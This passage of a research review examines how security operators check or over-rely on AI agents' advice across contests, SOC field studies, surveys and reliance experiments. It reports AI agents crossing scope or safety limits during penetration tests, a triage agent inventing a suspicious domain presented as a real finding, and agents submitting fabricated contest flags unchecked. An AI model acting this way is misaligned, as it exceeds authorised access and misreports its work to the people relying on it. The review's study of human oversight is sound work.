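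The count of 146 requests also overstates how much testers checked. It includes questions about progress and requests for explanations, and all of the requests went to the agent itself, so they led to an independent check only if the agent reran a test. Testers corrected the agent only 40 times, an average of twice each. They may have missed errors, or the agent may have made few. Like the contest chats, the records would miss much of what people read and worked out for themselves, though the researchers also had screen recordings.

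The median tester intervened 44 times, or about once every 11 minutes on average. The agents logged an average of 94 entries per intervention, so an agent can repeat a loop many times before the tester looks at it. In a chat, however, the operator has to relay every command and result, and gets a chance to notice the repetition each time.

Testers who intervened more tended to score higher, but this doesn't show that intervening helped. A tester whose agent has just broken into a new machine has more decisions to make than one whose agent has found nothing.

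Individual sessions are better evidence of how an intervention can end a loop. Participant A10's agent had stalled on one web application, so A10 sent it back to another, which eventually led into the internal networks. The agent that ran without a tester kept working on the application where A10's agent had stalled, and it never reached the internal networks. Participant A06 stopped a slow attempt to guess passwords and told the agent to try other targets first.

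The opposite mistake is to stop too early. Participant A13 stopped after accepting the agent's report that nothing promising was left to try, while A12 rejected a similar report and got further. The agent's assessment covered only the attacks it had tried or thought of, so it was weak evidence that no other route existed.

A12 asked for a wider search rather than another round of the same attacks, so the decision was more than persistence. The decision is also easier to judge now that we know there was a way in. On a better-protected network, the same instruction could have used up the rest of the day. One reasonable response to "nothing left to try" would be to ask for a list of what the agent had tested and how, and look for gaps.

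The agent also corrected a tester, participant A17, who had misread information about how the network was connected. An operator's own theory can start a loop as easily as a model's, and an operator who dismisses every objection from the model would have missed this correction.

### Questions that made the loop useful

Repeated exchange between an operator and a model isn't harmful in itself. User 21 in the contest reported no experience in any of its subjects, and the chats supported this. User 21 asked the model to explain things instead of repeatedly asking for the flag, then used the explanations to give it better instructions. User 21 solved several challenges and had the second-highest score among participants with no experience in the field.

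User 21 said afterwards that the biggest difficulty was not knowing what to ask, and that several solutions would have been impossible without the model. Persistence may have mattered as much as the questions, and one person's success doesn't show that the method would work for others. The contest also didn't test what User 21 could do later without help. Still, the chats show that a beginner can get out of a loop without understanding the subject at the start.

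A team that Xi and colleagues call P3 used a more structured method. The challenge was to work out a code that replaced each letter with another and changed every time the program ran. P3 told the model to answer with a one-sentence summary, two ranked hypotheses, and one exact input to try next. It also told the model to predict the output and explain what that output would mean.

This is still a loop, but each round tests something. If the output doesn't match the prediction, the team knows at once that an assumption was wrong. Having two hypotheses also makes it harder to treat the first as the only possibility. P3 gave the model the actual result after each step and asked for only the next step. The method suits a puzzle in which every input gives an immediate answer. The prediction would be less useful for an alert that an analyst can't easily test, though it might still show that the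 model's theory predicts nothing specific.

Another team, P1, asked the model to list several likely weaknesses and ways to test them before choosing one. The team then tested the model's reasoning with scripts or controlled requests. This takes more time at the start than prompting the model with "solve this", but the team has other paths ready if the first one fails.

### Contest results at different levels of autonomy

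Even if operators often keep a loop going, teams that guided an agent typically solved more challenges than teams that let one work alone in the more advanced contest that Xi and colleagues studied. Teams had ten days to solve 16 challenges and could choose how to use a model. The three teams that combined an agent with human guidance solved a median of nine challenges. The two teams with autonomous agents solved five and six, and the 17 teams that worked through conversation solved a median of two.

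Five teams are too few to show that more autonomy causes better results. The teams also chose their own methods, and those able to build or adapt an agent probably had more technical skill. Xi and colleagues make the same point. Their averages for the conversational teams are also uncertain, because the summary gives 2.7 solved challenges per team but the counts for individual challenges add up to 3.2.

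The contest data leave out many of the people most likely to have been stuck. They cover only the 22 of 38 teams that solved at least one challenge and submitted adequate records. The other 16 may have failed for many reasons, including a lack of time, but they could include teams with some of the longest loops. The data can therefore show that teams sometimes iterated blindly and still succeeded, but not how often blind iteration led to failure.

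SecurityBrief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) does compare weak and strong teams, in a much larger contest. Hack The Box collected the results during a three-day event, from 120 teams with AI agents and 958 without. Lower-performing teams with agents were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without them, and often got stuck in unproductive loops. Hack The Box, which sells training, blames limited oversight and limited skill with the tools.

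Among the top teams, those with agents completed challenges 312% faster. These results fit the pattern in the contest chats, where less experienced people found it harder to recognise a dead end. But teams again chose whether to use AI, and the article doesn't explain how Hack The Box identified loops or decided which teams were comparable.

Stronger models may prevent some loops by solving problems before an operator has time to get stuck. Carnegie Mellon University runs picoCTF, an annual contest for students and independent learners. The contest's organisers report in *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) that the median time to the first solution of a hard challenge fell from about 40 minutes in 2025 to 5 minutes in 2026. All of the top 50 teams solved every challenge. The platform doesn't record whether people used AI, but the organisers consider AI use the most likely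 explanation.

Most participants had a harder time. The average solve rate for hard challenges roughly tripled, but only to a little over 18%. Operators using current models may therefore get into fewer loops on routine problems, and the remaining loops may involve problems that neither they nor the model can solve quickly.

Some picoCTF participants let their agents work without a person involved, and the agents submitted wrong flags faster than any person could. Several participants contacted the organisers to contest disqualification and to ask them to get false answers removed from websites. They said their agents had found made-up flags on sites claiming to have the answers and had submitted them without checking. Kearns and colleagues describe this finding as preliminary, and participants facing disqualification had a reason to blame their agents. If their accounts are true, they had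 automated answer shopping so fully that they learned where the answers came from only after submitting them.

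## Field studies in security operations centres

Field studies show more realistically than contests how analysts use a model at work. But researchers rarely learn which of the model's answers were right, so these studies mostly measure what analysts asked and how often they agreed with the answers.

### What 45 analysts asked GPT-4

Singh and colleagues studied 3,090 questions from 45 analysts who had volunteered in response to a message on eSentire's internal chat. More than half of the analysts did first-line triage. One analyst asked roughly 600 of the questions, while 34 were light users. The ranking of the most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users.

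About 31% of the questions concerned commands. Typically, an analyst pasted in a command and asked what it did. Another 22% asked the model to write or edit text, such as an incident description, and 11% concerned code, scripts and search patterns. In *Collaborative Intelligence*, Lochner and Keplinger (2025) used software to sort ten months of SOC questions by topic and found that about 40% were attempts to understand complex strings of text. Lochner worked on both papers, which probably analyse the same trial, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

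About 70% of exchanges ended after one answer, if each lone question counts as an exchange. Lone questions made up 41% of all questions, and the other 59% formed 532 conversations. Only 11 of those conversations had more than ten questions, so long troubleshooting loops were rare here. A lone question doesn't show whether the analyst believed the answer, looked it up elsewhere or ignored it.

### Whether the analysts kept the decision

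Only about 4% of the questions asked for a verdict, such as "is it malicious". Of the 950 questions about commands, 3% did, and these came from seven analysts. Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to interpret evidence and made the decisions themselves. In a news release from CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the trial, one of the researchers describes GPT-4 as "leaving judgement calls to the human expert".

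The model couldn't close an alert, but the wording of an analyst's question is weak evidence of who made the judgement. Singh and colleagues found that when analysts asked about commands, the model often pointed out suspicious behaviour, inferred the command's purpose, and recommended what to do next. One reply explained that a command was trying to log in as a particular user without a password, so an analyst who had asked only what the command did would have received something close to a verdict.

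The opposite error would be harder to notice. If the model explains a malicious command as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the alert without asking whether the command is harmful. The researchers would then count the logged request for an explanation as a sign of independence.

People can also misjudge what influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment outside security, participants saw AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. The summaries were the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked them as such. Reading reviews is very different from triage, but the result suggests that people who prefer to rely on the evidence may still be influenced by an AI's account of it.

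The analysts may also have had practical reasons not to ask for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data. It often lacked the facts to judge a whole case, so even an analyst willing to let it decide would have had little reason to ask for a verdict.

One analyst stopped using the model after two wrong answers in a row, while two others kept using it for months after seeing apparent errors. The logs can't show how many wrong answers analysts accepted. CSIRO plans a follow-up that compares two years of logs with analysts' own accounts.

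### An AI companion in a university SOC

An agent that can search the logs can find many of the facts that GPT-4 lacked. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Al Faisal and colleagues (2026) describe an agent they built for a large university's SOC, where students do most of the first-line triage. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during 14 months of fieldwork and noticed that analysts spent much of their time copying values between systems and only a little of it judging alerts.

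Their agent, the Companion, reads a ticket (the record of an alert), looks up outside addresses in reputation services, and searches the logs for the university machine involved. It then identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can read data but can't change anything in the SOC's systems. The analyst decides how to close the ticket and signs the report.

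In the last four months, the researchers offered the Companion to experienced analysts, who chose when to use it. Six used it on 108 tickets between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of the six handled 100 of the tickets. The researchers then compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

Analysts reused the draft's text word for word on 35 tickets, in part on 63 and not at all on 10. The median overlap between draft and report was 96.7% on a measure that ignores word order. Even reports that analysts wrote from scratch scored about 50%, because they named the same machines and addresses as the draft, so a high score is easier to reach than it looks.

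Verdicts matched much less often, on 72 of the 108 tickets (67%). The paper's counts imply this breakdown:

| Companion's draft verdict | Analyst closed as benign | Analyst closed as uncertain | Analyst closed as malicious | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Uncertain | 26 | 12 | 2 | 40 |
| Malicious | 7 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

Much of the disagreement came from tickets where the Companion gave no definite verdict. On the 68 tickets where it gave one, analysts agreed with 60 (88%). Analysts deleted the recommended action on 34 tickets but usually kept nearly all of the remaining text, so reusing the text is weak evidence that an analyst accepted the judgement in it.

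### Where analysts changed the verdict

When analysts changed the Companion's verdict, they made it less serious 34 times and more serious only twice, so they did not accept every alarm. But they closed as benign all 38 tickets that the Companion had labelled benign, where a missed attack would be hardest to notice.

Analysts in Bono's trial also questioned the agent's alarms more than its all-clears. In the university SOC, however, the 38 all-clears may all have been correct. If one cleared ticket in 50 were a real attack, a set of 38 would contain none about 46% of the time. Analysts could therefore have agreed with all 38 whether they checked them carefully or not at all.

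Of the 26 uncertain tickets that analysts closed as benign, 15 came from an alert that fires when a machine uses a Cloudflare tunnel, a service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up these tunnels, but the Companion lacked this information. That local knowledge was a good reason to think most of these alerts were harmless, though a weaker reason to close any particular one, because attackers use the same service. The analysts also removed the Companion's statements of uncertainty from the reports on 26 tickets, so a colleague reading those reports later would not learn that the evidence had been unclear.

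The Companion and the analysts disagreed outright on seven tickets, and each time the Companion's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. Banstola and colleagues consider only one of these a clear error by the Companion. In that case, a machine had contacted a harmless website that shows visitors their internet address. Some malware uses such sites, so the alert included a link to an example of that malware. The Companion treated the example as if it had been found on the university's machine.

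The researchers regard the other six as judgement calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an address's clean reputation when its traffic matched a known attack pattern. In four of those five, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, and the analysts saw no need for further action. That may be a sensible way to run a SOC, but whether a ticket needs action is a slightly different question from whether somebody attempted an attack. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the study doesn't establish that the analysts were right in all seven disagreements.

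### The made-up domain and the screenshots

On another ticket about a tunnel, the Companion named a web domain as suspicious. The domain was in neither the alert nor any search result, but it fitted the pattern the alert described, and nothing in the draft distinguished it from a real finding. The analyst discovered the problem by asking where the domain had come from.

Banstola and colleagues take this as a sign that analysts stayed vigilant. It shows that one analyst checked one detail, but not how often analysts would notice such errors. Analysts sent the Companion a follow-up message on only 17 of the 108 tickets, and asked for raw evidence six times. However, they could check without sending a message, and on 51 tickets they added at least one screenshot of their own. Some of those screenshots probably came from independent checks, although analysts in this SOC routinely attach screenshots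 anyway.

Screenshots also contributed greatly to the Companion's adoption. Its first version reported search results as text, which analysts were reluctant to accept. One insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then made the software capture a screenshot of each page it consulted, an image the language model could not fabricate. Analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in the month before this change, and on 47.9% of the SOC's tickets in the last four weeks of the recorded period. Other improvements and analysts' shifts also affected use, but the researchers saw attitudes change soon after they added the screenshots.

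A screenshot is a quick check that a result is real, but it doesn't show that the Companion searched for the right thing or interpreted the result correctly. In the malware case, the Companion looked up the example from the alert in a malware database. A screenshot of that page would have been genuine but irrelevant to the university's machine.

Analysts could also rewrite the Companion's standing instructions to suit their methods and preferred report layout. Median overlap was 98.2% on tickets with rewritten instructions and 69.8% on tickets with the original ones. The paper links these changes to growing trust. A simpler explanation for at least part of the gap is that a draft in an analyst's own format needs less editing, whatever the analyst thinks of its verdict.

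The three main users estimated that the Companion saved them roughly 30% to 50% of their time, but nobody had timed their work without it. By the end, one of them told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." An analyst who uses it on every ticket no longer produces unaided verdicts to compare with the aided ones.

### Six months in a company's SOC

Analysts can also decide to trust a tool as a whole, which affects how closely they look at each answer. *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, 2026) describes this process at a multinational company. Two doctoral students joined the company's security team remotely for six months in 2025, did some of the analysts' work, and built tools with them. The study had 18 participants, including managers and people from neighbouring teams.

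One tool wrote search queries for the company's logs. Analysts disliked the first version, which relied mostly on examples from a vendor's website. Because it couldn't take in details from an alert, it filled some fields with generic or invented values. Such a query can fail without an error message, since a search for the wrong machine finds nothing.

The researchers added a box for log data and asked analysts for examples of their own work queries. The analysts were busy and slow to supply examples until the SOC's director told them to. After these changes, use rose and analysts found the tool less disruptive. Their early rejection was a reasonable response to bad output. Their later adoption is harder to interpret, because the tool had improved and management had also shown that it wanted the project to succeed.

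According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the tools' outputs as provisional and judged them in three ways:

- Interpretability: could they quickly inspect a result and compare it with what they already knew?
- Reliability: did similar inputs produce similar outputs?
- Fit with the work: did the tool save more effort than checking it required?

The last test resembles the rule for deciding whether to check a single suggestion. A model that makes the same mistake every time would pass the reliability test. The tests describe what the researchers observed, but the paper doesn't report how many outputs analysts tested or rejected, so it doesn't show how consistently they applied the tests.

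Another tool summarised incidents and proposed their root causes. A new recruit who used it regularly said, "I start my investigation with this to get an approach." This could be a good way to learn, but an analyst who begins with the model's explanation has no view of their own to compare it with, and a newcomer is less likely to notice a cause the tool left out.

Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues report in *Non-Disruptive Disruption* that the students asked three analysts about the tools a month after leaving, and two said the tools were still in use. Because the students had built the tools, the analysts may have been giving polite answers. The paper calls for research on whether relying on models to close tickets changes analysts' skill and judgement over time, which six months of fieldwork, much of it spent building the tools, could not establish.

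### What agreement can mean

An agreement rate such as the Companion's 67% combines several different situations. The analyst and the model may both have reached the right answer, or the same misleading data may have led both to the wrong one. The analyst may also have followed the model's draft, which could be right or wrong.

*Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes a ticket from an earlier test of the Companion. An alert suggested an attack on a website's database because a request contained the word "Reverse". The agent accepted the alert's label and called the traffic malicious. The researcher working on the ticket told it to examine the request itself, which was for an ordinary image with "Reverse(1)" in its filename. If the researcher had also relied on the label, both would have reached the same wrong conclusion without either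 influencing the other.

The table shows four ways a "benign" draft can lead to a "benign" report. All four look identical in the ticketing system.

| Analyst's view before seeing the draft | What really happened | What the agreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | No attack | Both were right |
| Benign | Attack | Both were wrong, perhaps because of the same data |
| Malicious | No attack | The analyst switched to correct advice |
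| Malicious | Attack | The analyst switched to wrong advice |

Many real tickets would fit none of these rows, because the analyst opens the draft before forming any view.

### How to tell the cases apart

In the left-hand column, the analyst must give a verdict before the draft appears, as in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, notes that this two-stage method has become standard in recent experiments.

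In a SOC, asking analysts for a verdict before they see the agent's draft would take up much of the time the agent saves, because they would have to gather the evidence by hand for that verdict to be meaningful. Researchers could ask for one on a random sample of tickets, perhaps one in twenty, but analysts who have just done a full investigation may be more likely to reject a wrong draft than they would be on an ordinary ticket.

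A less demanding option is to withhold the draft on randomly chosen tickets, as Bono did for a control group. If analysts close 95% of tickets as benign when they see a draft and 88% when they don't, the drafts have raised the share of benign verdicts by about seven percentage points, but this doesn't show whether the extra closures were mistakes. Random selection is essential because the university analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have chosen easy ones.

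Filling in the middle column requires finding out what really happened. A second analyst could investigate a sample of closed tickets without seeing the draft or the first analyst's report. That analyst would also need other evidence, such as records from the affected machine, because repeating the same searches could repeat the same mistake. The sample would have to be large. If one cleared ticket in 50 hides an attack, investigators would need to reopen about 149 to have a 95% chance of including at least one that does.

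Simulated attacks would produce useful cases faster. A SOC could run a harmless imitation of an attack on its own network and compare the agent's and the analyst's verdicts with the correct one, which is known in advance. If the agent wrongly clears the attack, researchers can see whether the analyst catches the error, without leaving a real intruder in place. This would directly test the fear of practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* that over-reliance would lead to missed attacks. Analysts who know that tests are under way may check more carefully, so the tests would have to be infrequent and look like ordinary alerts.

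## What operators say about their own checking

Surveys and interviews are the quickest way to find out whether operators check a model's advice, and they can include people whose employers would never release session logs. But respondents describe what they believe they do, or think they should do, and researchers can rarely compare their answers with their actual work.

### What penetration testers report

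Yu and colleagues surveyed 159 model users, and 74.8% said they substantially verify a model's assessments of weaknesses, attack code and suggestions before basing further testing on them. About 40 people admitted to building on output without substantial verification, a sizeable number given that the answer reflects poorly on them.

Most users (86.8%) said they still had to intervene in the model's work: 69.2% at key decision points, 14.5% frequently and 3.1% continuously. The paper's counts imply that 14 of the 60 people who mainly delegated whole goals reported no need to intervene, compared with 7 of the other 99. Those 14 may have had agents that performed well, but they may also have seen few reasons to step in because they rarely looked for problems.

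The paper doesn't define "substantial" verification, and other answers suggest that respondents used the word loosely. For vulnerability analysis, 44.2% said models could do the job alone or with limited human checking, yet at least 29 of those people must also have said that they verify substantially. They may just be cautious, or they may count a fairly light check as substantial.

Yu and colleagues asked all 167 respondents to imagine a model that could do the whole technical job, and 85% said they would still keep a person involved to some extent. Those respondents could give up to two reasons: 65.5% chose control of risks and safety boundaries, 53.5% verification of results, 40.8% decisions about the attack, and 27.5% handling of complex environments. One respondent's team had slowed its move to full automation because models were aggressive and hard to control on long tasks, which was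 a particular worry when a client's business had to keep running.

"To some extent" is easy to satisfy, and 103 of the respondents work in security, so they have a personal interest in the answer. Their reasons are more informative than the 85% figure, because the most common one would still apply if models made no technical mistakes.

Nearly all the responses apparently came from mainland China, so the exact percentages may not hold in countries with different models, tools and laws. Comparisons between groups of respondents are probably safer to generalize.

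### How the problems change with delegation

Model users also named the problems they met most often, up to two each. The table groups these users by how they mainly divided the work with the model and shows the share of each group that named each problem.

| Problem | Local assistance (18 people) | Subtask delegation (27) | Joint decision making (54) | Goal-level delegation (60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
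| Misread the environment or chose a wrong direction | 55.6% | 33.3% | 42.6% | 28.3% |
| Handled complex environments badly | 38.9% | 59.3% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| Wrote unreliable attack code | 38.9% | 37.0% | 38.9% | 18.3% |
| Made wrong technical judgements | 16.7% | 18.5% | 27.8% | 33.3% |
| Crossed scope or safety limits | 5.6% | 25.9% | 16.7% | 43.3% |
| Few or no noticeable problems | 5.6% | 0% | 5.6% | 15.0% |

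Crossing limits was the most common complaint among people who delegated whole goals, named by 26 of the 60. In the other three groups together, 17 of 99 named it, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The complaint doesn't become steadily more common across the groups, though, since it was more common under subtask delegation than under joint decision making.

Some of this follows from how the work is divided. A model that supplies one command at a time can suggest an unauthorised target, but the tester still has to run the attack. Because respondents could give only two answers, a new worry could also displace an old one. Complaints about unreliable attack code may have fallen for that reason, or because agents often test and repair their own code before anyone sees it.

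People who delegated whole goals were also the most likely to report few or no problems (15%, compared with 4% of everyone else), but they could report only the problems they noticed. In the experiment by the same researchers, all 20 testers with an agent began by delegating the overall task, and 15 of them went out of scope.

### How experts expected to share the work

For *Navigating Autonomy* (2024), Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, mostly managers, between November 2023 and January 2024, before agents became common. The experts described how they expected to decide what to delegate. For most of their daily tasks, they were imagining a tool they did not yet use.

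They considered how well a task suited a machine, how urgent it was, and how far they trusted the tool. They then weighed the benefits against the risks, which depended on how often the tool would make mistakes, how far the damage could spread, and whether somebody could undo it. This is close to the decision rule for checking a single suggestion. The experts matched tasks to five levels of autonomy:

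- Decision support: the tool summarises information for a risk assessment or drafts a policy.
- Human approval: the tool proposes isolating a machine during a major incident, and a person accepts or rejects the proposal.
- Human veto: the tool acts unless a person stops it. The experts found this level hard to apply.
- Execute and inform: the tool acts and then reports what it did, for example when configuring a firewall or running an automated penetration test.
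- Full automation: the tool handles routine work, such as continuous monitoring, without reporting each action.

Putting penetration testing at the fourth level now looks optimistic. The experts meant that level for urgent work and actions whose effects somebody could limit or reverse, and a tester can't easily reverse an attack on a system they had no permission to access.

One expert's principle was "never trust, and verify". But experts also expected to relax their control as a tool proved reliable, much as a manager would with a new employee. They would start it on minor tasks under close watch and later give it more freedom. Roch and colleagues consider some relaxation necessary, because a person who has to approve every action loses much of the tool's benefit and may respond too slowly to an attack.

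Relaxing control makes sense if mistakes are noticed. But in alert triage, a tool can seem reliable because nobody finds the attacks it misses. A run of good results is also weaker evidence than it seems. In the invented triage case, checking was worthwhile if the model wrongly cleared more than about one alert in 1,100. To be 95% confident that the model does better than that, an analyst would have to check about 3,350 cleared alerts and find no mistakes, even if the checks caught every mistake.

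### Reviews that lapse

A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* described how people can loosen their control over a model without deciding to. They begin to trust it because it works in daily life, then use it for security work, where it also does well. At some point "they skip the review, because it's easier, right?" They skip it again, until the model is making more and more of the decisions and nobody notices.

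The researchers classed this as a risk the manager anticipated, so it isn't evidence that reviews had lapsed in that SOC. The other interviews provide some direct evidence, as a few of the 25 practitioners, from 17 organisations, admitted that they did not always verify a model's output. Participants' explanations for over-reliance included time pressure, fatigue, growing familiarity, and wrong answers that sound logical. They also thought analysts feel less accountable when they share a decision with a machine, and managers asked who would be responsible for its mistakes.

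Most participants wanted someone to verify output before it took effect, and one engineer reported that experienced colleagues cross-check it by hand. Over-reliance received the highest risk rating in almost every interview. But the interviewer had introduced it as one of five risks to rate, so the rating doesn't show how many people would have raised it unprompted.

Participants often recommended safeguards that they did not have. Nearly all mentioned letting a model look up relevant documents before it answers, but only one reported using this method. They recommended running models on an organisation's own machines, but 19 of the 25 had used commercial cloud models in a SOC. This gap is understandable because such safeguards take money and skill, but recommending careful human review may be equally weak evidence that people do it.

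Participants' examples also show why checking can be hard. One engineer insisted that people must understand a script from a model before running it in a customer's environment. A red teamer, who attacks an organisation's own systems to test its defences, had used a model to write a script for stress-testing a network device without first studying the device's documentation. The red teamer also once gave a model a log in an unfamiliar format, along with the manual, and found the result very helpful. Someone who can't read a log is unlikely to notice that a model has misread it. Some participants similarly argued that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors, although others thought models help junior staff most.

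A majority wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This fits the phishing trial, in which analysts investigated an agent's alarms but more often accepted its all-clears. However, models that lean this way would also add to the large number of false alarms that makes analysts want a model's help.

### What practitioners write on Reddit

Nath and colleagues analysed 892 Reddit posts by practitioners, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 863 came from one large cybersecurity forum. No researcher had asked for the posts, so the posters had less reason than interviewees to give the approved answer, though they may still have wanted to impress their peers. The researchers couldn't confirm anyone's job, and they paraphrased the quotations to protect the posters' identities.

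Of the 58 opinions about reliability, 55 were negative. In ten posts, people complained that checking and correcting a model used up the time it was meant to save. One poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting the model as dealing with incidents. Another poster had checked and fixed a model's search pattern for a firewall and wasn't sure the model had saved any time.

In a post, a senior analyst wrote that their team used a model to analyse alerts but did not let it take action, an approach the analyst summed up as "trust but verify". The analyst also reported that average triage time had fallen from around 45 minutes to less than two. In two minutes, a person can read a summary and perhaps open one record, which may be enough for a routine alert but would not verify much of what used to be a 45-minute investigation. However, the reported time may cover only the model's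 part of the work.

Posters may also reduce the need for checking by choosing tasks carefully. Among posts that described a use already adopted, 28% concerned scripts and search queries and 26% reports, compared with 18% for triage and incident response and 6% for threat analysis. Nath and colleagues suggest that people adopt models where they keep control and can easily verify the result. That would be a sensible precaution, but session logs would not show it. General chat models are also good at writing scripts and reports, which could explain the pattern even if posters gave no thought to checking.

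### What reverse engineers thought of their own speed

Basque and colleagues surveyed 153 reverse engineers in 2024 and 2025, 43.1% of them students. About two-thirds found models useful only some of the time, and respondents complained of misleading answers that wasted time and reduced trust. The researchers asked about use and usefulness but did not measure how often people check the models' answers.

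The 48 people who went on to take part in the experiment also answered questions afterwards, so their impressions can be compared with their results. Forty-four agreed that the model had helped them understand functions faster. That group must have included at least 20 of the 24 experts, yet the experts' overall understanding rate barely changed. The experts may have remembered their quick successes with published algorithms better than the custom code that slowed them down. Of the 48 participants, 34 felt more confident in their solution when they had the model, although misunderstandings were equally common with and without it.

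### Statements beside behaviour

| Work | What people said | What researchers observed | Same people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | Most preferred to understand a command before running it | A median of 23 seconds from suggestion to pasted output, and few open rejections | Largely |
| Penetration testing | 74.8% verify substantially before building on output | 146 requests for information or a check among 1,131 interventions, and experts excluded 25.5% of candidate findings | No |
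| Alert triage | Most wanted a person to verify output before it takes effect | 46% missed an attack that an agent had wrongly cleared, against 17% without the agent | No |
| Reverse engineering | 44 of 48 said a model helped them understand functions faster | Experts' overall rate barely changed | Yes |

None of the observed figures measures how often people check, because people can check without leaving a trace. Still, in each row, operators describe their checking more favorably than what was observed suggests.

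Part of the difference probably comes from comparing different people in different situations. Many survey respondents test real systems for a living, while the contest competitors were mostly students who risked only a few wasted minutes. The 20 testers in the experiment by Yu and colleagues were more like the survey respondents, but they worked on a practice network, where they had less reason to be careful. None of these studies compared what operators say about their checking with what the same operators do when working for a client.

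How operators use the word "verify" may explain even more. A penetration tester who runs a model's attack code to see whether it works has verified it in the ordinary professional sense, and so has a competitor who runs a command within seconds and reads the output. But this doesn't help operators stay in scope, because running an out-of-scope command is itself the mistake.

Some respondents may also have relied on the model to verify results. In the survey, 79.5% used models to confirm weaknesses and their impact in at least 26% of cases, though only 36.8% thought models could do this alone or with limited human checking. Testers could truthfully say they had verified a result whether they had an agent rerun the test or only asked the agent if it was sure.

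People may also describe themselves as more careful than they are, since everyone in security knows that a professional should check. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* warns that participants may have overstated how thoroughly they validate output, even though they were promised anonymity. The penetration-testing survey was also anonymous, and a quarter of model users did not claim substantial verification, so the wish to look good did not shape every answer. Some people may also overstate their checking unintentionally, because an analyst who spent an hour checking one important answer will probably remember it better than the dozens that went unchecked.

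People who intend to check a model's advice can also fail to do so once they start working. The best evidence is the contest, where competitors stated their preference first and then worked under a deadline. SOC practitioners also blame time pressure, but the prescribing and pathology experiments give that explanation only mixed support. Under the SOC manager's explanation, even an analyst with time to spare could skip a review because the last hundred had found nothing.

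Low stakes and a broad meaning of "verify" could explain most of the gap for commands that are easy to undo. They explain the wrongly cleared attacks less convincingly, because the analysts in that trial were professionals who had been warned about wrong verdicts and were paid for catching attacks as well as for speed.

Yu and colleagues could have distinguished between some of these explanations because they had screen recordings of 20 testers working with an agent. They could have asked each tester at the end of the eight hours which results they had verified and how, then compared the answers with the recordings. The comparison would have shown whether testers overstate their checking or use the word more broadly than researchers do.

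## What makes operators check more, and what limits harm when they do not

A reminder to be careful is unlikely to help operators who already intend to check a model's advice. Changing how the model words its answers, or what operators have to do before they accept one, may help more. Technical limits can contain some of the damage from mistakes that operators still miss.

Most experiments on wording and procedure used medical questions, general knowledge or office writing. An operator who can test a model's answer by running a command may react to it differently from the people in those experiments.

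### Confident answers and stated uncertainty

The main security evidence on confident wording comes from Tariq and colleagues' phishing task, which gave non-experts a small chat model. About half of the model's answers were definite, such as "This is a phishing email", and people were much more likely to follow those. In a regression, definite wording multiplied the odds of following the advice by about 4.8.

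Definite wording may not have caused all of this. The researchers didn't assign it at random, and the model was probably more definite about obvious emails, which people could judge without it. Also, about 12% of its answers reached no conclusion, so people had no advice to follow. Still, some people followed confident wrong answers, and others ignored correct ones that the model had worded cautiously. Making a model hedge every answer could therefore replace some over-reliance with under-reliance.

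Each answer could instead come with an estimate of the model's uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Each person answered eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong, and could open links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on the words with the highest uncertainty.

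The highlighting raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, and agreement rose for both right and wrong answers. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They searched the web on 25% of questions instead of 34%, and their link clicks fell from 56% to 32%. (The link figures may be clicks per 100 questions, since one of the paper's ranges goes above 100%.) No format improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%.

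People may have taken the diagram to mean that somebody had already checked the answer. But the model produced both the scores and the answer, so relying on the scores still means relying on the model. Villavicencio and colleagues also note that models are often overconfident when they are wrong. Plain wording may work better than scores. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

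Chat services also warn users that the model can make mistakes, but because the warning appears with every answer, it can't help an operator decide which ones to check.

### Explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The language model's answers were wrong half the time. They came with or without an explanation, and with or without links to sources.

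| What came with the model's answer | People correct when the model was right | People correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether or not it was right. Sources helped people with both right and wrong answers, but people given sources without explanations still accepted 68% of the wrong ones. The experiment didn't compare long explanations with short ones, so it can't show whether length adds to the effect.

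On these figures, adding an explanation to the sources raises overall accuracy unless the model is wrong more than about 43% of the time. That calculation weights every mistake equally, so an analyst who is harmed far more by accepting a false all-clear than by doubting a correct one might do better with sources alone.

Most people (189 of the 308) never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one in every task that offered them. When the model was wrong, people who clicked were right 37% of the time and people who didn't were right 24% of the time. People who clicked also spent about twice as long on the question, 2.1 minutes instead of 1.1. People chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway.

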